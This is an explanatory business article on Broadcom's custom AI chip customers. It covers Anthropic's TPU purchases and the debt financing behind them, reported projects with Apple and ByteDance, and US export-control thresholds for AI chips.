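# Broadcom's custom AI chip customers: Anthropic, Apple, ByteDance and the unnamed others

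## What Broadcom does for a custom chip customer

Broadcom, based in Palo Alto, California, sells semiconductors and infrastructure software. Its fastest-growing business is helping a few developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, make their own AI chips. Broadcom calls these chips XPUs, while trade papers often call them ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits). Both terms refer here to a custom AI accelerator, a processor for the arithmetic of AI models that a supplier builds for one customer's workloads.

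The usual alternative to a custom accelerator is a graphics processing unit, or GPU. Nvidia, the dominant maker, sells the same GPU to every buyer, and the buyer adapts it to the job with software. A custom accelerator builds some of that adaptation into the circuits. On a December 2025 call, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that a designer can choose how much of the chip to use for multiplying large matrices, the bulk of a neural network's arithmetic, and how much for moving scattered data around (AlphaStreet, *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). The designer can also vary the memory. Training a model and running it afterwards (inference) call for different designs, and Tan said that each customer could therefore end up developing two lines of chips almost in parallel.

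Specialisation makes a custom chip somewhat less flexible than a GPU, whose owner can rewrite software when models change instead of possibly having to wait for the next chip. Even so, Google's own accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which it develops with Broadcom, also runs other companies' models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses it on a large scale. A company can therefore be one of Broadcom's XPU customers without having designed an XPU.

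### From specification to delivery

The customer knows what takes the most time when its models run, so it starts by specifying what the chip should compute, how much memory it needs and how fast data must move. These requirements change between generations. The TPU version 8i, which Broadcom began shipping to Google in mid-2026, has more memory and bandwidth than the previous TPU, Ironwood, though both are mainly for inference.

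Broadcom then turns the specification into something a factory can make. On Broadcom's September 2026 earnings call, Tan listed the company's contributions, starting with SerDes, the circuits that move data on and off a chip at very high speed over a small number of wires, followed by chip-to-chip links and memory. Some of the memory (SRAM) sits on the processor. The rest comes as stacks of separate memory chips beside it, known as high-bandwidth memory or HBM. One accelerator now contains several pieces of silicon, so someone also has to join them on a common base, called a substrate, and this packaging has become a hard engineering problem.

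When the design is complete, Broadcom sends it to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chip manufacturer, a step called tape-out. A mistake found after tape-out can require another pass through the factory and delay the chip by months. Tan said in September that Broadcom's TPUs had consistently reached production without a second pass. Broadcom is also bringing part of the packaging in-house, at a plant in Singapore that should start making substrates in fiscal 2027.

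A customer with a working chip still needs it made in volume. "Anybody can design a chip in a lab that works well," Tan said in March 2026, in CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success*. He said the harder part is making 100,000 of them quickly, with few enough defects to be affordable. Broadcom also buys scarce inputs in advance, and Tan said at the time that it had secured advanced wafers, HBM and substrates for 2026 through 2028. That supply may matter to customers as much as the engineering does. Liu (2026), in *MediaTek, Marvell, Broadcom battle for ASIC supply through 2028*, cites industry sources who say that the three design firms now compete for these inputs as well as for design contracts, and that supply will determine how much revenue each can earn.

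Broadcom can sell a customer chips alone or a rack, which is a complete cabinet of accelerators, memory and networking parts, but it is unclear which it delivers. In December 2025 Tan described an order from Anthropic as "a real system sale", with Broadcom responsible for the whole rack. Six months later, in Broadcom's *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, an analyst asked whether the company had settled the matter, and Tan replied, "No racks." In September he said that customers ask for capacity as chips "or in some cases, even in the form of racks". He did not reconcile the three statements. The price of a rack includes parts that Broadcom buys from others and passes on at or near cost, so a $10 billion rack order contains much less than $10 billion of Broadcom's own products.

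To use the chips, the customer also needs land, electrical power, a finished building and the ordinary server memory that Broadcom does not usually supply. Broadcom and its customers therefore measure deployments in gigawatts, the electrical power of the data centres that will hold the chips.

Customers' gigawatt plans are a poor guide to Broadcom's revenue. In September Tan described customer plans totaling roughly 30 gigawatts over fiscal 2027 and 2028, and forecast AI revenue of about $345 billion for the same two years. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, calculated that this came to $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $40 billion for a competitor. Tan said this proved that custom chips cost less than half as much. Later in the same call, he put Broadcom's content at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $345 billion pays for only 11 to 17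 gigawatts. Tan did say that Broadcom had assumed "somewhat less" than 30 would be ready in time, but this is a shortfall of about half. The gigawatt figures are best taken as customers' ambitions, and the revenue forecast as what Broadcom is prepared to be held to.

### Why customers build chips, and why they might leave

Lower cost is the main attraction. Liu (2026), in *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year*, reported that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said Google recovers its spending on AI servers in under two years, and in half that time when the servers use Google's own chips. Tan has made a stronger claim about Jalapeno, the accelerator Broadcom developed with OpenAI. He said in September that it outperforms Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, matches the newer Vera Rubin on OpenAI's workloads and does the job at half the cost of a GPU. Both men have a commercial interest in these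 claims, since Kurian rents out TPUs and Tan sells them. Tan also did not make clear whether "cost" meant the price of a chip, a data centre or a given amount of computing.

Control is another reason. In December 2025 Tan said that customers designing their own chips "prefer to control their own destiny". He contrasted this with moving from GPUs to TPUs, which he called "transactional" because a company can make that purchase fairly quickly, while designing an accelerator takes years and commits the company to a direction.

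A customer that wants more control may eventually question whether it needs Broadcom. Under an arrangement called customer-owned tooling, the customer's engineers take the design through to tape-out and the customer deals directly with the foundry. The design partner loses its margin on every chip and keeps at most some licensing fees for circuits. Vivek Arya of Bank of America raised the possibility on the December call. Tan called it "an overblown hypothesis" and did not think it would happen. (AlphaStreet prints the answer under Arya's name, but it is plainly Tan's.) He argued that an LLM developer has to decide where to put its people. Chip technology keeps moving and Nvidia is not slowing down, he said, so a developer whose in-house chip is merely adequate will fall behind rivals with better ones.

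This argument is persuasive for a young company making its first chip, but weaker for Google, which has been making chips for about ten years and has the money to hire whomever it wants. Tan could hardly have told investors anything else, because the forecast of $230 billion in AI revenue for fiscal 2028 depends on a handful of customers staying. Broadcom's results statement lists the loss of significant customers among its risks.

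A customer can also keep Broadcom and add a competitor, as Google has done. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, is working on the TPU 8t, a sister chip to the TPU 8i. *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026) describes industry debate over whether Broadcom and MediaTek will both lose orders as Google adds partners. Tan replied in September that Broadcom had shipped its version first, although MediaTek's project started earlier, and that a long-term agreement with Google would bring in tens of billions of dollars a year.

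### Customers and revenue in 2026

Three of the customers are easy to identify. Google, the oldest customer, buys successive generations of TPUs under that long-term agreement. Meta is taking three generations of its MTIA accelerator by the end of 2027, for inference and for recommending content. OpenAI received its first Jalapeno chips in mid-2026 and plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of them in 2027.

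Broadcom (2026) reported AI semiconductor revenue of $16.7 billion for the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026, more than three times the figure a year earlier. Tan said that XPUs made up 73% of it, or about $12.2 billion. The other $4.5 billion or so came from AI networking, such as the switches that connect thousands of accelerators. Broadcom also sells these products to companies that use GPUs, so not all of its AI semiconductor revenue comes from custom chip customers.

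Broadcom's whole semiconductor segment, which includes chips for broadband, storage and phones, had revenue of $20.8 billion. *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (Wheatley, 2026) mistakenly gives the segment's sales as $16.7 billion.

Broadcom's fiscal year ends around the start of November. Fiscal 2025 closed on 2 November 2025, according to Broadcom (2025), and fiscal 2026 on 1 November 2026.

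| Quarter of fiscal 2026 | Ended | AI semiconductor revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 February 2026 | $8.4 billion |
| Second | 3 May 2026 | $10.8 billion |
| Third | 2 August 2026 | $16.7 billion |
| Fourth | 1 November 2026 | $21.7 billion (Broadcom's forecast) |

Broadcom plans to publish its fourth-quarter results on 9 December 2026. Its fiscal year starts before the calendar year, so an order from "the third quarter of 2025" arrived between May and early August, and when Tan refers to 2027, he means the fiscal year that began in November 2026.

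Revenue covers what Broadcom has shipped, while backlog covers orders it has received but not yet delivered. In December 2025 the AI backlog was $73 billion, for delivery over 18 months, and Tan said roughly $20 billion of that was for products other than XPUs. The backlog can change quickly. In the second quarter of fiscal 2026, customers placed more than $30 billion of new AI orders while Broadcom shipped $10.8 billion. Announcements are weaker evidence of sales than either revenue or backlog. Broadcom and OpenAI announced 10 gigawatts of chips in 2025, but when analysts pressed Tan about the deal that December, he called it an agreement about where the two companies were headed. By June 2026 Broadcom had a contractual commitment from OpenAI for 1.3 of those gigawatts.

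### How anyone knows who the customers are

Most of these statements come from Broadcom's earnings calls, the public webcasts it holds each quarter after publishing its results. Executives read prepared remarks and then take questions from financial analysts. Their answers are less careful than the prepared remarks and often more informative.

Tan also declines to name customers on the calls. In December 2025, two analysts asked whether the newest customer was OpenAI, and he told the second, "I did not answer it and I'm not answering it either." Custom chip suppliers normally work under confidentiality agreements, and the customers have good reasons to want them. A chip takes years to develop, so competitors who hear about it learn what a company will be running years from now. Nvidia learns this too, and the company is probably still buying GPUs from it. Broadcom has little to gain by annoying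 a customer worth billions, but it wants investors to know that the customer exists, so it gives a number without a name.

Evidence about the customers falls into four grades of reliability. Broadcom's own statements are the best evidence for orders and shipments, because the company knows what it has sold and can be punished under securities law for lying about it. Its statements are less reliable when they concern a competitor's chip or revenue two years away. Even the plain numbers need checking. On the September call, chief financial officer Amie Thuener gave the semiconductor segment's gross margin as 76%, then corrected it to 67% during the questions.

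A customer's statement is just as reliable on whether the customer has a chip, but often doesn't mention who helped make it. Press reports citing unnamed people are less reliable, though they supply most of what is known about Apple and ByteDance. Readers can't tell how well placed the source is, even if the reporter can. Other articles that merely repeat such a report add no independent evidence.

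An analyst's inference tends to be stated with more certainty as others repeat it. Tan said in June 2026 that Broadcom expected "some diversity of sources" at Google because Google's needs were growing so fast. The bank Macquarie read this as an admission that Broadcom was gradually losing part of its share of the TPU work. The news site Investing.com reported Macquarie's note. In Taiwan, TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026) picked it up under a headline that says Broadcom admits to losing TPU orders, though Tan had not mentioned losing any.

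## Anthropic: from an unnamed order to the largest expected customer

Broadcom announced the order three months before it named the customer. In September 2025 Tan told investors that the company had been working with several prospects "on their own AI accelerators". According to the transcript in AllMind's *AVGO Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, one of them had ordered more than $10 billion of AI racks, so Broadcom now called it a customer.

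In October, Charlie Kawwas, the president of Broadcom's semiconductor business, denied that the unnamed customer was OpenAI. OpenAI had been the popular guess because it was designing a chip with Broadcom and so matched the description. The two companies announced their 10-gigawatt plan that same month.

Tan identified the customer as Anthropic on 11 December 2025. In the call, which AlphaStreet transcribed, he said the $10 billion order was for racks of Ironwood TPUs. Anthropic had since placed another order, worth $11 billion, for delivery in late 2026.

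Anthropic had already announced in October that it was taking more TPU capacity, which Anthropic (2026) later described as part of its work with Google Cloud. Tan disclosed that Broadcom was selling some of the hardware itself, and for how much. His wording in September had misled people, intentionally or not. Anthropic's order was for Google's accelerator, so it was evidence of demand for TPUs but did not show that another AI developer had finished a chip with Broadcom.

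### A Google chip that Broadcom sells

Google owns the TPU's architecture and software, as Tom's Hardware explains. Broadcom usually sells the finished chips to Google, which can rent them to other companies through its cloud, as it has to Apple. Broadcom also supplies computing capacity to Anthropic more directly. In April 2026, Broadcom, Google and Anthropic extended their arrangement to cover several gigawatts of later TPUs from 2027, most of them in the United States.

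Anthropic may eventually want a chip of its own, but Tan's remarks are weak evidence that it is designing one. He said on the September 2026 earnings call that Anthropic and OpenAI both want to create silicon with the best cost and performance (Statementdog, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*). The details he gave were all about OpenAI, whose first chip was shipping, second was close to tape-out and third was in development. For Anthropic he named only TPUs, and he didn't name any chip for 2028.

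Tan had called a move to TPUs "transactional". By that standard, Anthropic, which he expects to be Broadcom's largest customer, has less engineering tying it to Broadcom than OpenAI or Meta has. Its ties to Broadcom are mostly contractual, and the largest is a lease. Anthropic also has other suppliers. In April 2026 it committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon's cloud business, including on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

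### Racks or chips

Kirsten Spears, then Broadcom's chief financial officer, said on the December 2025 call where Tan described the "system sale" that racks would contain more parts whose cost Broadcom passes on. She therefore expected gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, to fall, but gross profit in dollars to rise.

As a made-up example of how both can happen, suppose Broadcom sells $100 of its own chips, which cost it $30. It could instead sell those chips inside a rack, along with other companies' parts that it buys for $50 and resells for $54.

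| Illustrative sale | Chips only | Rack |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $154 |
| Cost of goods | $30 | $80 |
| Gross profit | $70 | $74 |
| Gross margin | 70% | 48% |

The rack brings in $4 more profit, but the margin drops by 22 points. If Broadcom resold the parts at cost, the profit would stay at $70 and the margin would be about 47%.

In March 2026 Tan declined to say how much of the business was racks and how much was chips. In June he said it was all chips, and Spears added, "We're in the chip business only", according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Neither executive explained the change.

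The most likely explanation is the financing that Tan announced on the same call. A separate company buys the hardware and leases it to Anthropic, so Broadcom no longer has to buy every part of a rack and resell it. Tan nearly made this connection himself when another analyst asked about smaller chip projects. He said that Broadcom was driving towards "a chip business model", then turned immediately to the new vehicle for funding the chips. This is still an inference, and his later remark that some customers ask for capacity in racks does not fit it well.

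Broadcom's margins give the June answer some support. Gross margin in the semiconductor segment was about 70% in the quarter to early May 2026 and 67% in the next, when Broadcom was shipping Ironwood to Anthropic in high volume. A large volume of racks like the hypothetical one would probably have cut it further. Amie Thuener, who succeeded Spears in June, attributed the decline to the growing share of XPUs and the amount of memory in them. Tan advised watching operating margin, which also accounts for research and other running costs. In that quarter it rose to 61%, as segment revenue grew 127% from a year earlier and operating expenses grew 22%.

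The change also makes the original orders harder to interpret. In December a Morgan Stanley analyst totaled them at $21 billion of rack revenue. After Broadcom's March call, analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would record $21 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. If Broadcom now sells only the chips, the same number of racks should bring in less than $21 billion. Tan did not restate the figure in June.

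### From 1 gigawatt to 16

Tan's forecasts for Anthropic grew through 2026.

| Statement in 2026 | For 2026 | For 2027 | For 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan, March | 1 GW | Over 3 GW | – |
| Broadcom filing, April | – | About 3.5 GW, starting in 2027 | – |
| Tan, June | Over 1 GW | Another 5 GW, starting in 2027 | – |
| Tan, September | 1 GW | Another 5 GW | Another 10 GW |

The April and June figures both describe Broadcom's April agreement. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* quotes the filing, which gives 3.5 gigawatts as Broadcom's part of a larger commitment by Anthropic. In June, Tan may have been citing the whole commitment, or Anthropic may have asked for more. He did say then that Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans were far ahead of what Broadcom had expected six months earlier.

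In June, deployment of the 5 gigawatts was to begin in 2027, so some could have arrived later. In September, Tan expected Anthropic to deploy all 5 in 2027. The additional 10 gigawatts in 2028 would bring the total to 16. Tan said this put Anthropic on course to become Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027 and remain so in 2028.

In September, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked why Google, which says it can't get enough chips, was not taking more of them. He also asked how Broadcom could be sure of Anthropic's and OpenAI's business when both depend on cloud companies for buildings and power, and those companies might prefer other chips. Tan conceded that the two use other companies' clouds for now, but predicted that they would eventually run their own data centres. He didn't answer the question about Google.

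Money is the other constraint. The first financing deal raised $35 billion for 1 gigawatt. At that rate, the remaining 15 gigawatts would need about $525 billion. By the end of October 2026, Broadcom had announced only one further deal, for $63 billion. Costs will vary between generations, and Anthropic can raise money in other ways, but the 2028 forecast depends on a lot of borrowing that nobody has yet arranged.

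### Who lends, and who owns the chips

Broadcom set up what it calls the AI XPU platform in June 2026 with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The platform is meant to fund more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. Thuener said it would cover the difference between the two companies' current cash flow and what they have to spend up front. Tan said Broadcom's other four XPU customers can fund their own spending.

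The first instalment, of $35 billion, closed that month. According to Augment, a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows the money, buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Apollo and Blackstone arranged the loans and sold parts of them to other investors in three classes of notes, worth about $6 billion, $25 billion and $4.5 billion. Anthropic reportedly planned to put the chips in data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

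Lenders to such a vehicle could lose money if Anthropic stopped paying the lease and the used chips were then worth less than the remaining debt. Broadcom covers much of the resale risk with a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up some of the shortfall if the hardware is worth less than an agreed amount. For example, if $20 billion of guaranteed debt remained and the chips sold for $12 billion, Broadcom could have to pay the other $8 billion.

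Broadcom's maximum exposure on the first deal is about $29 billion. On the September call, an analyst at Melius Research cited the figure from Broadcom's quarterly filing, and Thuener confirmed that it still held. She had earlier described such guarantees as "modest" and low in risk. The risk may be low, but $29 billion is more than four-fifths of a $35 billion deal. In June, Tan had also resisted the word "backstop", telling an analyst that Broadcom was simply providing the chips, although it was also guaranteeing most of the debt.

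The second deal was larger. In August, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reported talks with Apollo and Blackstone about raising more than $60 billion. On 26 October, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) set out a similar structure. A new vehicle will buy accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Apollo is not among the lead partners this time. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first lien debt, which has first claim on the hardware if the vehicle defaults. Blackstone is providing the committed part of the second lien debt, which has the next claim.

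Broadcom guarantees residual value up to the size of the first lien. The companies did not publish that size, but two people familiar with the deal told Reuters it was about $43.5 billion (KSL, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*). That would leave about $19.5 billion of the financing outside the guarantee.

Broadcom's two guarantees total about $72.5 billion, though part of that figure rests on Reuters' unnamed sources. That is the most Broadcom might pay, and the expected cost should be far lower. A bill close to that total would strain its finances, since it had $24 billion of cash at the beginning of August and its record quarterly free cash flow was $13.7 billion. One report in October put the total backing at $92 billion. It may have added the $29 billion guarantee on the first deal to the full $63 billion value of the second. If so, the figure is too high, because Broadcom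 guarantees only part of the second deal.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic itself, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026), which relays a Reuters report based on the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share offering. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPUs, and Broadcom will lend up to $42 billion towards it through convertible notes, debt that can turn into Anthropic shares. Broadcom may bring in a financing partner, and Anthropic did not expect to sell any of the notes before the offering. A month before this report, Thuener had told investors that the platform used outside lenders "rather than providing the direct financing ourselves". That was accurate for the platform, but investors could easily have taken it to mean that Broadcom wasn't lending to its customers.

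### The worry about suppliers financing buyers

A supplier that helps its customer borrow can report sales years before it learns whether the customer could afford them. If Broadcom's AI revenue grows because Broadcom is guaranteeing the purchases, the growth is weaker evidence of demand than it looks. Tan said in the October announcement that the deal "validates that there is capital available" for AI computing. The guarantee somewhat weakens that claim, since the senior lenders are relying partly on Broadcom's credit. Blackstone's second-lien money is better support for it, because that money is repaid after the guaranteed debt.

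Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that Broadcom's role as both hardware supplier and financing partner creates "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to computing. Broadcom's pricing could limit how much Anthropic can buy. A default could also make much of the lease fall due at once, and Anthropic could use little of the $42 billion to cover it.

Nvidia has also used its own balance sheet to support chip sales, and Dina presents Broadcom as following its example. 황 (2026), in *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원*, contrasts the two companies. In August 2026 Nvidia announced a plan with six financial firms to attract more than $500 billion of outside capital, and the firms would judge the hardware's value for themselves. Broadcom takes on some of the risk that its chips will lose value. 황 adds that the conditions under which Broadcom would have to pay in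 the October deal are not public.

Broadcom responds that the customers can be relied on to pay. Thuener said in September that demand was already locked in, and that the labs' improving profitability and the lasting value of the chips supported the guarantees. Tan compared Anthropic and OpenAI to two geniuses in outer Mongolia who need help to get to college. He said each gigawatt could bring them $30 billion in annual revenue, which would make the financing a great investment for Broadcom.

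Anthropic's sales make this more plausible than it would have been a year earlier. Its run-rate revenue, recent sales projected over a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April 2026. Augment gives a later company figure of $47 billion. The TPU lease averages about $25 billion a year, but Anthropic also has to pay Amazon, its staff and other bills, and its October filing disclosed steep losses.

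The weak point in Broadcom's argument is that a slump in demand for AI would both make it harder for Anthropic to pay its lease and lower the price of used TPUs. Broadcom would then have to honour its guarantees just as its own chip sales were falling. The credit rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but has warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom did several such deals in a short period. The second deal came four months after the first and was nearly twice the size.

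## Apple, ByteDance and others: what unnamed sources reported

Broadcom and Anthropic have both confirmed Anthropic's purchases from Broadcom. Claims that Broadcom is helping Apple, ByteDance, xAI and Microsoft build AI accelerators come mostly from unnamed sources. Apple and ByteDance buy other products from Broadcom, and journalists and analysts sometimes take those purchases as a sign of an accelerator project.

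### Apple's Baltra

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that Apple was developing its first server chip designed specifically for AI. The site cited three people with direct knowledge of the project, but only one of them as saying that Broadcom was working on the chip's networking technology. Apple called the chip Baltra internally and expected it to be ready for mass production by 2026.

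Apple planned to make its server chip, Baltra, with N3P, one of TSMC's most advanced processes, according to Republic World's *Apple Reportedly Developing Server Chip With Broadcom’s Help* (2024), which draws on Reuters. Neither Apple nor Broadcom immediately responded to Reuters' questions. TechRadar's *Apple set to build a server chip to service its own AI* relays a report that Apple had cancelled a high-end Mac chip, made of four smaller chips joined together, so that engineers in Israel could work on Baltra. The cancellation suggests that Apple took the project seriously.

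Apple's devices send AI requests they can't handle to Apple's own servers, a system called Private Cloud Compute. Those servers have run on Mac processors such as the M2 Ultra. A Mac processor mostly works alone, but AI server chips often have to work together because a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. A 400-gigabyte model, for example, would need at least three M2 Ultras, which have at most 192 gigabytes each. Each chip would do part of the arithmetic for every word the model produced, and the chips would have to swap partial results before starting the next step. If the links between them were slow, the chips would spend much of their time waiting, and adding more chips would help very little.

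It is unclear whether the "networking" Broadcom was working on meant links between pieces of silicon inside one package, between chips in a server, or between servers. SiliconANGLE's *Apple working with Broadcom to develop custom chipset for AI* (2024) speculates that the work may have involved Broadcom's new method of stacking pieces of silicon face to face. Both the method and Baltra were due to enter production in 2026.

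Any of these would be a much smaller job than developing a whole accelerator, which Broadcom does with Google. Apple has its own chip designers and already buys its processors from TSMC. If it handles Baltra the same way, Broadcom might earn only a licence fee, or the price of one small piece of silicon in the package. Baltra could then contain Broadcom technology without making Apple the same kind of XPU customer as Google.

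In *Apple is developing specialized chips for glasses, new Macs, and AI servers*, Bloomberg's Gurman (2025) cited his own sources on the server chips, which Apple planned to complete by 2027. He cited The Information for the component developed with Broadcom. The article therefore adds evidence that the project exists, but it is not a second source for Broadcom's involvement.

Gurman also reported that Apple was considering versions with two, four or eight times as many main and graphics cores as the M3 Ultra, then its most powerful Mac processor. The M3 Ultra is two pieces of silicon joined, so the larger versions would probably need many more pieces and very fast links between them. That would explain why Apple wanted help with networking. It also makes Baltra sound more like an enlarged Mac processor than a TPU, though Apple may have changed the design since.

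In December 2025 the Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News cited its own sources for Broadcom's role and said Apple would begin deploying the servers in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Apple Reportedly Pushes In-House AI Chip, Eyes 2027 Server Deployment* (2025). The newspaper also drew on the technology site Wccftech, so it is hard to tell how much of its report was new.

The reports also disagree about the manufacturing process. In April 2026 TechNode, relaying the Chinese outlet TechWeb, named N3E, an earlier version of TSMC's 3-nanometre technology than N3P. Wccftech's *Apple’s AI Server Chip “Baltra” Likely To Be Used Primarily For AI* attributes the same claim to earlier reports, which it dates to spring 2024. That date looks wrong, since the Baltra story did not break until December. Apple may have changed its plans, but N3P is better supported because it comes from a report whose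 sources knew the project directly.

The dates are easier to reconcile. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expected Apple's server chips to enter mass production in the second half of 2026, according to Sohail's *Apple mass producing in house server chips in H2 2026*, so they could be running in data centres in 2027.

Nothing published in 2026 shows that Apple has kept to this schedule. In July, Holt wrote in *Apple is reportedly shopping for AI chip companies* (2026) that the M2 Ultra servers did not seem powerful enough. MacRumors reported in *Leaked Images Give First Look at Apple's AI Servers* (2026) that photographs of a machine captioned "Apple M5 Server" appeared online in August. The person who posted them thought the machine was most likely part of Private Cloud Compute. If so, Apple was still building servers around Mac processors shortly before Baltra was supposed to replace them.

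A September report by The Information described a different project, servers that Apple would sell to other organisations. MacDailyNews' *Apple weighs return to server market with M8 Ultra AI machines* (2026) says these would use a future Mac processor, the M8 Ultra, and would not go on sale before 2029. Apple was discussing using Nvidia's links because its internal options seemed too slow and expensive for larger deployments. This is a little surprising if Broadcom had already solved the problem for Baltra, but the two projects may have different requirements.

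Apple may also be building its own expertise. In November it advertised for a manager to take light-based connections for its server chips from concept to mass production, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explores Using Light to Move Data Between Server Chips* (2026). As of early December 2026, neither Apple nor Broadcom had announced Baltra.

### Apple's other links to Broadcom

Apple rents Google's TPUs, which are AI accelerators that Broadcom helped make. On the December 2025 earnings call, Tan said that Apple, Cohere and SSI use TPUs for cloud computing. Cohere is a Canadian developer of language models, and SSI is Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Some transcripts replace Cohere with "Coherent", the name of an American maker of lasers and optical parts.

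Apple had confirmed its use of TPUs more than a year earlier. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, a 2024 paper by its researchers, says that Apple trained its server model on 8,192 fourth-generation TPUs. Broadcom's customer for these rented TPUs is Google, so investors can't infer anything about Baltra from Apple's use of them.

The other link is much older: Broadcom supplies parts for the iPhone, including the chips that connect it to mobile networks, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. In July 2026 the companies extended this business. Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, describes agreements to supply "a range of custom ASIC silicon products" for several generations of Apple products through 2031. Two days later Apple (2026) valued the commitment at more than $30 billion and said it would lead to the production of more than 15 billion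 chips in the United States. Apple named wireless parts that Broadcom makes in Fort Collins, Colorado, including filters that let a phone pick out its own radio signals. Broadcom will spend $1.5 billion to expand and modernise its plants there.

Neither statement mentions Baltra, servers or AI, but much of the coverage does. *Apple Commits $30 Billion To Broadcom For The Secretive Baltra ASIC* (Saleem, 2026) presents Baltra as a main purpose of the deal. Morningstar, an investment research firm, says in its note *Apple* that the custom chips are "likely for artificial intelligence". *Apple's US$30 billion Broadcom deal puts its server-chip plans back in focus* (Wang, 2026) makes the connection more cautiously. The word "ASIC" probably encouraged this interpretation, but a radio part made for one phone company can also be an ASIC.

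The numbers in Apple's announcement suggest that the deal is mostly for phone parts. If the whole $30 billion paid for 15 billion chips, they would cost an average of $2 each, while an AI accelerator costs thousands. The agreement could still include an AI chip, because Apple also mentioned custom silicon and did not say that Broadcom would make everything in the United States. Sriram and Rooprai (2026) were more restrained than most in their Reuters report, *Broadcom secures role as key Apple supplier with chip deal through 2031*, which treated the deal mainly as relief for investors who had feared that Apple would replace Broadcom's components with its own.

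They also cited analysts who put Apple at about 20% of Broadcom's annual revenue, a share that is almost certainly out of date and could make Apple look like a large buyer of AI chips. Wheatley gives Broadcom's revenue for the quarter to August 2026 as $29.6 billion. A fifth of that would be $5.9 billion, more than the roughly $4.1 billion that all of Broadcom's customers together spent on its non-AI chips in that quarter.

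### ByteDance

ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, runs Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. On 24 June 2024 Reuters reported that ByteDance was working with Broadcom on an advanced AI processor. The article, as carried by The Edge Malaysia, cites two sources familiar with the matter. They said TSMC would make the custom chip on a 5-nanometre process and that it would comply with US export restrictions. One said design work was well under way but the chip had not reached tape-out. The sources did not expect TSMC to start making it that year.

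Bloomberg published a more cautious account the same day, *TikTok-owner ByteDance is talking with U.S. tech firm Broadcom* (Huang, 2024). One person familiar with the discussions said the two companies had talked about a 5-nanometre chip but had not reached a deal. The person added that Broadcom already supplied an older 7-nanometre AI processor for ByteDance's data centres.

These accounts overlap more than they seem to, because engineers can begin designing a chip while their companies are still negotiating over who will pay for production. An outsider could describe that as either a project or talks. But "well under way" implies more commitment than Bloomberg's source described, and neither report establishes which description was right.

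ByteDance then said that the Reuters report was false, according to *TikTok Owner ByteDance Denies Reported Tie-Up With Broadcom on Advanced AI Chip* (Lv, 2024), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Lv does not say which part ByteDance disputed. The denial is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because ByteDance could truthfully deny a joint project if it had only held talks. ByteDance also had reasons to play down any project. The United States had passed a law two months earlier to force the sale of TikTok, and publicity could have drawn Washington's attention to the chip.

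The claim about the 7-nanometre processor may be the more important one. If Bloomberg's source was right, ByteDance was already buying an AI chip from Broadcom in 2024 and could be one of Broadcom's unnamed customers. Yicai did not report any denial of this claim. However, it comes from one unnamed person, who did not say what the processor did or whether Broadcom had designed it for ByteDance alone.

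Broadcom has publicly named ByteDance as a buyer of its switches, including Bailly, a switch for AI clusters with optical connections built into the package. ByteDance could use these switches with any company's chips, so the purchases do not show that it has a custom accelerator.

### How a chip can comply with export controls

The US rules restrict chips mainly by how powerful they are, so a company can comply by designing a less powerful one. The first version, in October 2022, covered chips that were both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links to other chips, which it could sell in China. A year later the US government dropped the link-speed test and restricted the A800 as well.

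The October 2023 rules, which were in force when Reuters described ByteDance's chip, use two measures. Total processing performance is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Performance density is that figure divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. The limits for data centre chips are as follows.

| Total processing performance | Restricted if performance density is |
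|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any value |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Under 1,600 | Not restricted |

A hypothetical chip that does 250 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a total processing performance of 2,000. If its silicon covers 700 square millimetres, its density is about 2.9 and it is unrestricted. If the silicon covers only 500 square millimetres, the density is 4.0 and the chip is restricted. The designer can therefore comply by making the chip slower, or by making it larger without making it faster.

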